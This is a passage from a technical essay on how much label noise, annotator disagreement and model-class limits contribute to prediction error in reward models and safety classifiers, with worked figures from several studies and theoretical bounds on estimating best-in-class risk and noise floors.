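Someone who dislikes long answers may choose consistently, but their choices still count as noise for a model that doesn't know who is judging.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of rewards for each response, so that they can identify diverging pairs. On MultiPref, the best of these models had an accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary model was slightly worse than chance at telling diverging pairs from pairs with high agreement, and the new one was moderately better.

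The equal accuracy is unsurprising, because accuracy depends only on which response a model ranks higher. Both models rank responses by average reward, so their rankings are always consistent, and their equal accuracy is not evidence about preference cycles.

Pooling different people's votes also loses information about how strongly they feel. Suppose two annotators supply equal numbers of votes and 60% of all votes favour A over B. Both annotators might choose A 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.4 for each. Or one might choose A 99.99% of the time and the other 20%, for differences of 9.2 and −1.4 and an average of 3.9. Because the pooled votes are the same in both cases, Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average reward of even two annotators from unlimited pooled votes.

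### Flat curves on subjective tests

Larger models and more data don't improve all preference predictions equally. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one and measured the models' log loss on three kinds of test.

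On adversarial tests, where the worse response has a flaw such as an inserted factual error, the loss fell steadily with more data for every model size. On objective tests, where one response is verifiably correct, the largest model improved on all of them and the smallest on none. On subjective tests, which were labeled by Arena users, trained annotators (HelpSteer2) and GPT-4, more data did not lower the loss at any model size and sometimes raised it.

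Noise is at most part of the explanation. It limits how far the loss can fall and makes improvements harder to see, but it doesn't explain why the loss would rise. Overconfidence could cause a rise, because on an evenly split pair the loss is 1.13 nats when the rewards differ by 2 and 0.69 when they are equal. However, in a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues refitted the scale of the rewards to each test set, which should correct for overconfidence, and more data still brought no improvement. The curve was also flat on the GPT-4 labels, although a single AI judge is probably more consistent than a crowd.

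The one-number restriction probably isn't the cause in the Arena and HelpSteer2 tests, because they compare only one pair of responses per prompt, and a single pair can't form a cycle. Model size did make some difference, as the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human-labelled tests once the researchers controlled for style.

The best-supported explanation is that StackExchange voters used different criteria from the people and the AI model that labelled the tests. Accuracy in predicting held-out StackExchange votes, which are also subjective, kept rising with more data and larger models. Accuracy in predicting the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers had also kept rising when the training labels came from the same workers. So accuracy on subjective labels can improve with scale when the same population supplies the training and test data.

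Style accounts for some of the mismatch. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the StackExchange pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the pairs won by shorter answers then rose steadily, as the models learned to rely less on length. Relying less on length helps to predict StackExchange votes but lowers accuracy on a test whose judges like long answers.

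This effect was measured by combining each reward with four features of the response: its length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Adding these features noticeably lowered the loss on the Arena and GPT-4 labels, and lowered it more for larger models and longer training. The error that these features removed can't be noise, because the features can be computed from the response. It is not a limit of the class either, since a reward model could learn to favour long answers. The correction made little difference on HelpSteer2, so the flat curve there has some other cause.

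Further training on other preference datasets also shows that Arena votes were still partly predictable. With style controlled, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons predicted 64.8% of the Arena votes correctly. Training on about 800,000 comparisons from another collection instead raised accuracy to 68.1%, and starting from the StackExchange-trained model raised it to 68.9%.

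The effect of more StackExchange data depended on an AI judge's instructions. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 responses and scored the winners on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told that answers should be concise, results kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge gets no such instruction, the largest model did best after 0.6 million pairs.

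## How much of the disagreement over safety labels is noise?

Safety labels, unlike preferences between two answers, can usually be judged right or wrong against a written policy. Annotators still often disagree about them. Some of the disagreement comes from lapses of attention, which are noise that no model could predict. Some comes from annotators being more or less strict, which a model could predict, and some comes from badly worded rules, which a developer can rewrite.

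Four studies give recent figures. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026), university students judged whether difficult prompts were harmful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026), native speakers labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. In *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng et al., 2026), annotators chose whether an assistant should allow, warn, review or refuse. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026), the labellers were five language models, which judged responses about drugs and weapons from the public BeaverTails dataset.

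| Study | Items | Labellers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues | 225 prompts that classifiers found hard | Two or more students per prompt | Kappa 0.55 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 540,000 tweets from a single day | Three native speakers per tweet | Kappa 0.50 (0.36 to 0.65 by language) |
| He and colleagues | 27,819 requests and answers | Two of five annotators per item | 85.5%, kappa 0.755 |
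| Oesterling and colleagues | Responses about drugs and weapons | Five language models | 80% to 90% for each pair |

The choice of items alone can change agreement a great deal, so these figures don't show which task is hardest. Suppose annotators agree on 99% of clear items and 65% of borderline ones. With the same annotators and rules, overall agreement is 97% if 5% of the items are borderline and 82% if half are. Ferrao and colleagues kept only prompts to which a set of classifiers gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65, so their kappa describes agreement on borderline prompts.

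The effect can be very large in practice. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had three language models apply the same definition of non-violent crime to two datasets. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the models split on 84 of every 1,000 conversations. On WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, they split on about 1.7 per 1,000 after weighting to match real traffic. (The study reports disagreement between pairs of models there: 1.4, 1.6 and 0.4 per 1,000. When three raters split on a yes-or-no question, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the split rate is half the sum.)

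Rare labels also distort the comparison. When Tonneau and colleagues had annotators mark scams, raw agreement was above 97%, but the average kappa across languages was 0.25.

Selection also affects comparisons with older labels. The students' labels differed from the original dataset's on 27.5% of prompts. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students disagreed with each other on about 22.5% of prompts, which is only slightly less. In that case, the 27.5% would be weak evidence of a serious problem with the original labels.

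### Slips, settled differences and unclear rules

Annotators may disagree because one of them slipped and gave a label they would not usually give to that item. They may instead have a settled difference, in which case each would give the same label again. Or the rule may be unclear, so that two careful people who both want to follow the policy read it differently.

These sources overlap. A labeller who settles on one reading of an unclear rule will apply it consistently, while one who wavers between readings will seem to slip. Oesterling and colleagues use a similar three-way division, but their first category, operational failures, also includes misunderstandings of the task. Someone who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake repeatedly, so a model given the labeller's identity can predict it.

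Whether a settled difference counts as noise therefore depends on what the predictor receives. Let $X$ be the item, $A$ the annotator and $Y$ the label. Then

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X, A) + I(Y; A \mid X).$$

The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the annotator helps predict the label once the item is known. It can't be negative, so the entropy of a label given the item and the annotator is never higher than its entropy given the item alone. This holds on average across annotators, but an unusually erratic annotator can be harder to predict than the group.

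Suppose that 60% of annotators would normally flag a message, 40% would normally pass it, and each gives the opposite label by mistake 10% of the time. A new label is then "violation" with probability 0.58. A model given only the message has a noise floor of 42% under 0-1 loss, or 0.68 nats under log loss. If the model is also given the annotator's identity and normal decision, the floor is 10%, or 0.33 nats.

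The same reasoning applies to guidelines when a dataset pools labels from several policies, because knowing which policy the annotator followed can lower the error floor. Rewriting a policy, however, changes the labels, so it creates a new target with its own floor.

A moderation system usually can't reach the lower floor because it has to either remove the message or leave it up for everyone. Whichever it does, at least 40% of annotators in this example would disagree with the decision on reflection.

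### Removing the slips from toxicity labels

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often people would disagree with a classifier's decision if their labelling slips were removed. It defines an annotator's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. The calculation has four steps.

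The first is to estimate how often people slip. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability $p$, independently each time, then two of their labels for the same item differ with probability $r = 2p(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

The Jigsaw toxicity dataset of 1.8 million online comments includes about 100,000 repeat labels, which can be used to measure how often annotators contradict themselves. Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments by how divided the votes were, since people probably slip more often on contested comments. Where 55% to 60% of votes were "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of 17.6% per label.

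The second step corrects the vote shares. If $u$ is the observed share of "toxic" votes and $u^*$ is the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic", then $u = (1-p)u^* + p(1-u^*)$, and so

$$u^* = \frac{u-p}{1-2p}.$$

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, the corrected share is 65%. The third step is to draw ten new test labels per comment from the corrected shares, and the fourth is to score a classifier against those labels.

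On that comment, slips account for a minority of the 40% of votes for "not toxic". About 28 percentage points come from people whose settled view is "not toxic", and the other 12 come from people who would normally say "toxic".

To see how much disagreement limits scores, the researchers tested an oracle that gives each comment the label most of its annotators chose. Precision below is the share of flagged comments' labels that are "toxic", and recall is the share of all "toxic" labels that are on flagged comments. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "toxic" label belongs to a higher-scoring comment than a randomly chosen "not toxic" label does, counting ties as half.

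| Predictor and test labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, individual votes | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Oracle, votes with slips removed | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Trained model, majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Trained model, votes with slips removed | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Removing slips reduced the oracle's shortfall in precision by about a fifth, and its shortfalls in ROC AUC and recall by less. By this estimate, most of the disagreement about toxicity comes from annotators' settled views rather than slips. The oracle's recall of 0.49 means that about half of all settled "toxic" judgments concern comments the majority considers acceptable.

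The oracle sets an upper limit on accuracy but not on the measures in the table, although Gordon and colleagues describe its results as the highest that any classifier could achieve. The trained model's recall (0.499) is slightly above the oracle's (0.494), and a model that flagged every comment would have a recall of 1. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, and the oracle gives only yes-or-no answers, so a model that ranked comments by their share of "toxic" judgments would score higher. The trained model's ROC AUC of 0.73 therefore doesn't show that it had reached a limit.

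The researchers checked the method on 2,662 cases where one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most common answer as their primary label. The estimated slip rate was 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%. However, the correction closed only 27% of the gap between the oracle's accuracy on single votes and its accuracy on primary labels.

The formula can also underestimate the slip rate. People may remember their earlier answers, which makes repeat labels look too consistent. The estimate is also too low when some annotators slip more often than others. If half of them never slip and half guess at random, their repeat labels differ 25% of the time. The formula then gives a slip rate of 14.6%, although the true average is 25%.

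### Inferring what each annotator's policy is

Repeat labels can show that a person has a settled view, but not what the view is. Oesterling and colleagues try to infer it from the labels. For BeaverTails, they had a language model list the safety-relevant words and phrases in the texts, merged these into 483 concepts such as "ammunition", and marked which concepts each text contains. For each annotator, they fitted a simple model that classifies a text as safe unless certain concepts, or combinations of concepts, appear. Comparing two annotators' models shows which concepts matter to one and not to the other.

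In a test with a known answer, one copy of GPT-4o labeled examples after being told to treat weapons as safe, and another after being told to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models recovered this difference from the labels alone.

They then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, but some annotators flagged conversations because the user was offensive, even when the reply was fine. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question, and the instructions were unclear about both. Groups of annotators also differed. For example, most college-educated annotators considered a reply suggesting tea for a cough unsafe, while most of those with a high-school education or less did not.

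All of these patterns could persist if people labelled the same items again, so anyone using a repeat-label test would treat them as settled views. The first is a misunderstanding that better training could fix, while the last may be a real difference of opinion. Unclear rules are harder to classify because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose opinion to adopt, as the researchers acknowledge.

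The method is better for finding possible reasons for disagreement than for measuring how much each one contributes. On BeaverTails, the policy fitted to each language model reproduced 71% to 83% of that model's labels, whereas any two language models agreed on 80% to 90%. Another language model's labels would therefore usually have predicted a language model's labels better than its own fitted policy did.

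### 301 splits for people, 84 for models

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, tried to remove the ambiguity from the rules. They wrote a long document, which they call a constitution, for each category of harm. The one for harassment has over 300 lines, with required elements, a decision procedure, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. Four people labelled 392 HarmBench conversations using these documents, and so did models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how often three raters were not unanimous about whether the user intended harm.

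| Category | Splits per 1,000, three people | Splits per 1,000, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Only the first row has a large gap, about 118 conversations against 33. The other two rows differ by two to four conversations each.

A single rule might explain most of that gap. The study describes 100 similar requests about copyrighted material that one annotator flagged and three did not, although the document lists piracy as a non-violent crime. If the annotator who flagged them was always among the three people counted, these requests account for up to 100 of the 118 splits, leaving as few as 18, which is fewer than the models had in total. If that annotator was never among the three, these requests caused no splits and something else must explain the gap.

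The evidence that vague rules cause disagreement is clearer for models. On WildChat, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.0 when given the full document. Some of that drop may come from fewer flags, because the document allows a flag only when every required element is unambiguously present, and raters who rarely flag anything rarely disagree. The human raters used only the full documents, so the same comparison can't be made for them.

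Some disagreements remained even with the long documents. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these and found that in most of them, each model cited a different provision of the same document.

### Do the models agree because they share errors?

The split rate puts no useful limit on shared errors. If the three models made mistakes independently, 84 splits per 1,000 would imply an error rate of only about 3% each. If they also shared one wrong reading that affected 10% of conversations, each model's error rate would rise to about 13%, but splits would fall to 76 per 1,000, because the models never split over a mistake they all make.

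The researchers improved their documents by running several models on other data, looking for disagreements and adding rulings to settle them. This doesn't rule out shared errors either, because a mistake that every model makes causes no disagreement.

The copyright requests give a hint that some shared mistakes remained. Across all three categories, the majority of people and the majority of models reached different verdicts on intent in 91 cases. If three of four people really did pass all 100 copyright requests, then most of the models must also have passed at least nine of them, against the written rule. (This assumes that the count of 100 is exact and refers to the labels for intent.)

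*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides direct evidence of a shared bias in toxicity labels. It compared seven language models with crowd labels on news comments, and all seven were too quick to flag comments that address someone as "you". Claude Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

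Haiku's labels were also very consistent, with only 2.4% changing when Yue and Vance had it label a sample again. The deconvolution method would therefore remove almost no slips and would treat the bias as part of Haiku's consistent labeling. A panel of models that shared this bias could be unanimous and wrong.

Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so toxicity appeared to rise with depth in Haiku's labels but fell slightly in the crowd's. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made the distortion about a fifth larger. These models answered a short question, so a detailed policy might still reduce the bias.

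### Unanimous mistakes lower the apparent floor

Agreement measures whether annotators label consistently (reliability), not whether the labels capture the intended target (validity). Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases and found two systematic failures. Annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive, for example by marking a conversation as financial harm but not also as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming language without applying the rules, as when they flagged a death threat with no identifiable target.

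Either failure can raise or lower agreement, depending on how many annotators share it. On the 100 copyright requests, three of the four annotators made the same mistake, and the fourth's dissenting votes add 6.4 percentage points to the apparent noise floor over all 392 conversations. If the fourth had made the mistake too, that contribution would have disappeared, but the share of labels that break the written rule would have risen by the same 6.4 points. A developer who tracked only agreement would have recorded this as an improvement.

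If every annotator disagrees with the document, that can also mean the document is wrong. The first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures. It missed 26 HarmBench cases, most of them requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 cases harassment. Berlin and Swanda later revised the document, and its miss rate fell from 65% to 48%. The annotators' agreement couldn't show which of the 23 were their mistakes and which were gaps in the definition, so someone had to decide what the category should cover.

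### If safety labels have no correct answer

Some developers consider disagreement over safety labels a useful signal and reject the idea that each text has a single correct label. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) built Polish safety classifiers from more than 60,000 ratings of 6,885 texts by over 1,500 volunteers. They consider safety a matter of social consensus, so they trained on soft labels. A text that 66% of volunteers consider hateful gets a different label from one that all of them consider hateful. They did not report agreement statistics because, in their view, these assume a single correct label.

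This approach makes sense if the target is public opinion. The share of people who object to a text is then the correct answer, and disagreement is not noise. The approach is harder to defend for a platform enforcing a written rule, because a majority of annotators can misread the rule, as they did with piracy.

Even when opinion is the target, the soft labels are noisy because each text has only seven or eight ratings. If 60% of all potential raters would call a text hateful, the share in a panel of eight has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Raters also make slips, which Gordon and colleagues found in more than one in six votes on some contested comments. Without repeat labels from the same raters, we can't tell whether a 60–40 split reflects stable disagreement or a more one-sided opinion with many slips.

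The classifiers also have to produce yes-or-no answers. To calculate F1 scores, Wróbel and colleagues count a text as hateful if at least 60% of its raters said so, but they count the model as flagging it if its predicted share exceeds 50%. If four of seven raters (57%) called a text hateful, a model that predicted this share exactly would flag the text, and its answer would count as an error.

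## Can the best error in a class be measured without finding the best model?

Labels can't show what a class of models can represent, however many annotators supply them. Measuring the best-in-class risk $R_H$ directly would require finding the best model in the class and testing it, and nobody knows how to find the best possible weights for a large neural network. But $R_H$ can be bounded without that model, and for a few simple classes it can be estimated.

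### Training error below, test error above

Let $\hat R(h)$ be the average loss of a hypothesis $h$ on a random training sample, and let $h_{\min}$ be the exact empirical minimizer, the member of the class with the lowest training error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(h_{\min})\big] \;\le\; R_H \;\le\; R(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } H.$$

The right half holds because $R_H$ is the lowest risk in the class. For the left half, suppose $h$ is any hypothesis in the class, chosen before the sample is drawn. The minimizer's training error is never higher than that of $h$, whose average training error over samples is its risk $R(h)$. The minimizer's average training error is therefore at most $R(h)$ for every $h$ in the class, so it is at most $R_H$.

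For example, a class could contain two predictors, one that flags every message and one that flags none. If 60% of labels are "violation", the best error in the class, $R_H$, is 40%. On three random messages, the lower of the two training errors is one third unless all three labels agree, when it is zero, so it averages 24%. The predictor with the lower training error is the worse one 35% of the time, so its average test error is 47%. With 100 messages, its average training error is 39.9% and its average test error is 40.4%.

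For larger finite classes, *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, proves that with $N$ hypotheses and $n$ examples, the chance that any hypothesis's training error differs from its true risk by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If none differs by more than $\varepsilon$, the lowest training error is also within $\varepsilon$ of $R_H$. With a million hypotheses, about 88,000 examples are enough to measure $R_H$ to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That is a quarter of the 350,000 that the standard bound requires to find a hypothesis within one point of the best. But measuring $R_H$ this way still requires searching the whole class for the lowest training error.

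The left half is useless for a network that can fit its training data perfectly. Such a network has a minimum training error of zero whatever the labels are, so the bound shows only that $R_H$ is at least zero, even if the labels are coin flips and the true $R_H$ is 50%.

Stopping training early doesn't help, because the training error is then no longer the minimum and could be higher than $R_H$. The training loss of a language model that sees each passage once doesn't help either, because developers usually record it on each batch before the model has learned from that batch. It therefore behaves like a test loss and belongs on the right.

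The right half always holds, but a model's test error includes its training shortfall as well as the approximation gap. In the moderation example at the start, the trained model's risk was 9% and $R_H$ was 7%. If the network could memorize its training set, the two halves would only narrow $R_H$ to between 0% and 9%. Repeated labels could raise the lower end to the noise floor of 5%, but they would not separate the approximation gap from the training shortfall in the remaining 4 points.

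### Measuring a linear fit from pairs of examples

For linear predictors, there is a way to estimate $R_H$ that skips the search. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, consider items with $d$ numerical features and a numerical label $y$, under squared error. In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated, and the features and the label all have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear predictor then multiplies each feature by its correlation with the label. If $\beta$ is the list of these $d$ correlations, the share of the label's variance that the best predictor leaves unexplained is

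$$R_H = 1 - \|\beta\|^2.$$

Finding the predictor means estimating $d$ separate numbers, which takes on the order of $d$ examples. But $R_H$ depends only on $\|\beta\|^2$, the sum of their squares, and two independent examples already give an unbiased estimate of that:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y_1 y_2\,(x_1 \cdot x_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[y_1x_1]\cdot\mathbb{E}[y_2x_2] = \|\beta\|^2.$$

If the features carry information about the label, two items with similar features tend to have labels on the same side of the average. The estimator measures this tendency over all pairs of examples.

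A single pair is almost pure noise, but $n$ examples contain $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. When the labels are unrelated to the features, the standard error is about $\sqrt{2d}/n$. With 10,000 features and 2,000 examples, the standard error is 7 percentage points of the variance. An ordinary linear regression would fit the same examples exactly, which gives no information about $R_H$. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows only as $\sqrt{d}$. No method can do substantially better, because with fewer than some constant times $\sqrt{d}$ examples, pure noise is indistinguishable from labels that are 99% predictable.

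The labels don't have to follow a linear rule. The estimate includes both the noise and anything a linear function can't express, so it estimates $R_H$ itself. Subtracting a separate estimate of the noise floor would give the approximation gap.

The requirement of uncorrelated features is much more restrictive. Developers can rescale correlated features if they know the correlations, but learning the correlations takes at least on the order of $d$ unlabelled examples. When the correlations are unknown, Kong and Valiant combine products over chains of three or more examples, which saves fewer labelled examples. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of labelled examples grows as $d^{1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, or $d^{0.9}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. That guarantee also assumes a linear rule plus independent noise, and some limit on how large the weights and features are. Without that limit,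 the whole signal could lie in combinations of features that hardly vary, and every method would need on the order of $d$ examples.

The best error is even harder to estimate for yes-or-no labels. Kong and Valiant's guarantees for them assume normally distributed features and labels generated by a logistic model. For arbitrary labels, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the best linear classifier is 99% accurate or none reaches 51%, so no efficient method can do this unless P = NP.

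They also tried the regression method on 150,000 wine reviews, predicting each wine's score from its tasting notes. They report consistently accurate estimates, though they first used the full set of unlabelled notes to even out the variances of the features. The same data show how much $R_H$ depends on the class. A linear model using the average of each note's word vectors explained about 34% of the variance in scores, and one using averaged products of pairs of word vectors explained about 53%, so at least 19 percentage points of the variance left unexplained by the first model were not noise.

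The method also applies to a linear layer on top of a fixed network, because the network's outputs can serve as the features. It doesn't apply when training also changes the network, as it usually does for large models.

### Tolerant testing and nearest neighbours

Computer scientists call a similar problem tolerant testing, where the task is to decide whether some hypothesis in a class comes close to a target or all of them are far from it. *Active Tolerant Testing* (Blum and Hu, 2017) solves it for rules that answer "yes" on at most $d$ intervals of a line and "no" elsewhere. The algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled from an unlabelled pool. It estimates the error of the best such rule to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^6}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ labels, however large $d$ is, while finding a nearly best rule takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

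Because of the sixth power, an accuracy of 10 percentage points takes about 2.3 million labels, ignoring constant factors, so the method saves labels only for rules with more than about 23,000 intervals. It is best seen as proof that measuring $R_H$ needn't take more labels as the class grows.

Blum and Hu's results for nearest-neighbour classifiers are more practical. Suppose a hospital has a large pool of unlabelled scans and wants to know how well such a classifier would do if doctors labelled all of them. It can draw a random new scan, find the most similar one in the pool, have doctors label both, and check whether the labels match. About 4,600 pairs are enough to estimate the error to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the pool. This measures the error of one learning algorithm, so it is only an upper bound on the risk of the best possible predictor.

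Researchers have since estimated learnability in several other settings. *Estimating decision tree learnability with polylogarithmic sample complexity* (2020) does so for decision trees and lists earlier work on contextual bandits and kernel regression. None of these methods covers a deep network trained end to end.

Computing time can be an obstacle even for simple classes. A conjunction is a rule that requires several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds a predictor with an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best conjunction's, though the predictor need not be a conjunction. With $n$ possible conditions, the algorithm takes time roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{n^{1/3}}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this grows faster than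 any polynomial in $n$.

### Coin flips that look like a rule

Without assumptions about the data, the noise floor can't be estimated with any useful guarantee of accuracy from examples that each have one label. When there are two possible labels, the noise floor lies between 0% and 50%, so always guessing 25% is never wrong by more than 25 percentage points. Devroye and colleagues prove that for every sample size and every estimator, there is a data distribution on which the estimate is wrong by an average of 25 points, or arbitrarily close to 25.

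The proof compares two worlds with, say, ten billion equally likely inputs. In the first, every label is a fresh coin flip, so the noise floor is 50%. In the second, each input's label is set once by a coin flip and never changes, so the noise floor is zero. A sample of 10,000 examples has only about a 0.5% chance of containing the same input twice. Without a repeat, the data look the same in both worlds, so no estimate can be close to the true noise floor in both.

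The same argument applies to the best-in-class risk of any class that can fit every labelling of those ten billion inputs. In the first world, every hypothesis has a risk of 50%, and in the second, some hypothesis has a risk of zero. More generally, if a class can fit every labelling of $m$ inputs, no method can guarantee a useful estimate of $R_H$ from far fewer than $\sqrt{m}$ examples. For classes with no limit on $m$, Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that there is also no useful guarantee of how close a trained model comes to $R_H$.

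Collecting a second label for each input would usually show within a few dozen items whether the labels are coin flips or are determined by the input, since the two labels would differ half the time in the first case and never in the second. This is why soft-label estimators can work where estimators based on single labels fail.

The theorem allows a different bad distribution for each sample size. *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) shows that no rate of convergence can be guaranteed even when the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. For any sequence of estimators, one for each sample size $n$, and any sequence of positive numbers $a_n$ that approaches zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution on which the expected error of the estimate is at least $a_n$ for infinitely many values of $n$. With $a_n = 1/\ln n$, for example, the expected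 error is at least about 7 percentage points at a million examples and 3.6 at a trillion, if those sizes are among the bad ones.

As the training sample grows, some classifiers approach the lowest possible error on every distribution, so their held-out error approaches the noise floor. Nearest-neighbour rules do this if the number of neighbours they consult grows at a suitable rate. But no sample size guarantees that the held-out error is close to the noise floor.

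Upper bounds on the noise floor are also still possible, since a model's held-out error provides one without any assumptions. Useful lower bounds are not, because a method that rarely overstates the floor in the second world must nearly always return zero there, and therefore in the first world too.

Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, extend the negative result to squared error, but show that a rate of convergence can be guaranteed if the average label changes gradually as the features change. One of their estimators pairs each item with a close neighbour and takes half the average squared difference between the two labels. Two nearly identical items have nearly the same average label, so most of the difference between their labels is noise. The squared difference is halved because the difference between two independent labels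 has twice the variance of one. The method estimates the lowest error that any predictor could have without fitting a good predictor.

Its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With $n$ examples and $d \geq 5$ features, the bound on the estimation error shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$. Halving the bound takes 32 times as many examples with 10 features and about $10^{15}$ times as many with 100. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) gives an estimator for two-class problems under a different smoothness assumption, but it also converges more slowly with more features. Images and text have thousands of features, so these guarantees are of little use unless the data have a much simpler underlying structure.

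### One trained model or the whole training procedure

A test set measures the error of one trained model, but a developer who says a training method "gets 5% error" is usually also making a claim about how it would perform with other training samples. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish the risk of a single model from the risk of an algorithm at sample size $n$, which is the average risk of the models it produces from random training sets of $n$ examples. They ask whether an analyst with $N$ examples can certify that this average is below a threshold $\tau$.

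The analyst may run the algorithm as often as they like, on real or invented data, but may not reason from its code. The test must also be valid for every algorithm and every distribution, certifying a bad algorithm with probability at most $\alpha$. When the loss is 0 or 1, the labels are noiseless and the algorithm is in fact perfect, the chance that it gets its certificate is at most about

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1-\tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

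This comes from comparing the algorithm with a second one that works perfectly unless its training set contains some rare kind of example, in which case it always fails. If these examples are just common enough that a fraction $\tau$ of training sets contain one, the second algorithm's risk is about $\tau$, so a valid test may certify it with probability at most $\alpha$. But with probability $(1-\tau)^{N/n}$, none of the analyst's $N$ examples are of the rare kind, and the analyst can't tell the two algorithms apart. Inventing data doesn't help, because there are infinitely many possible examples and the analyst doesn't know which kind to try.

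With $\alpha$ set to 5%, the limits for a perfect algorithm are:

| Claim to certify | Highest chance of success with $N = n$ | Data needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Error below 50% | 10% | 4 training sets |
| Error below 10% | 5.6% | 26 training sets |
| Error below 1% | 5.1% | 276 training sets |

Cross-validation and other ways of reusing data hardly help, because a method that splits the data into separate training sets, trains a model on each and tests each model on one fresh example already nearly reaches the limit. A similar limit applies to comparing two algorithms.

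If the loss has no upper bound, the chance of success never exceeds $\alpha$, no matter how much data there is. This applies to log loss unless the developer stops the model from giving any label a probability near zero.

An algorithm is stable if removing one training example barely changes its predictions. Luo and Barber prove that the same limit holds for a stable algorithm unless it is so stable that all its trained models have nearly the same risk. In that case, testing one model is enough.

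Despite the theorem, a held-out set of moderate size can still measure a finished model's error, and therefore give an upper bound on $R_H$. The theorem rules out an assumption-free claim about the training recipe, and extrapolation makes the problem worse. A scaling law forecasts the loss for training sets larger than any the developer has used, so $N/n$ is below 1. With a tenth of the target data, even the easiest claim in the table has at most a 5.4% chance of success. Scaling-law forecasts are often accurate anyway, but they depend on the assumption that the measured trend continues.

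### A million errors in a billion queries

Suppose a developer somehow learned that $R_H$ is exactly 0.1% for a system that answers a billion queries. Even the best model in the class would then make about a million errors. The average doesn't show which queries those are. The model might have a 0.1% chance of failing on every query, or it might always fail on one topic that makes up 0.1% of traffic and never fail elsewhere. If that topic grew to 1% of traffic, a model that fails only on that topic would make ten million errors, while one that fails equally often on every query would still make about one million.

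Choosing the model with the lowest average error can also make things worse for a small group of users. Suppose one model is wrong 0.1% of the time for everyone. Another is never wrong for 99% of users but is wrong 9% of the time for the remaining 1%. The second model has the lower average error, at 0.09%, but it fails the small group 90 times as often.

The average doesn't measure severity either, because 0-1 loss counts a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose as one error each. A million errors could include 100 dangerous ones or 100,000 without changing the average. A developer can give dangerous errors more weight, but someone has to choose the weights, and the result is a new loss with its own $R_H$ and possibly a different best model.

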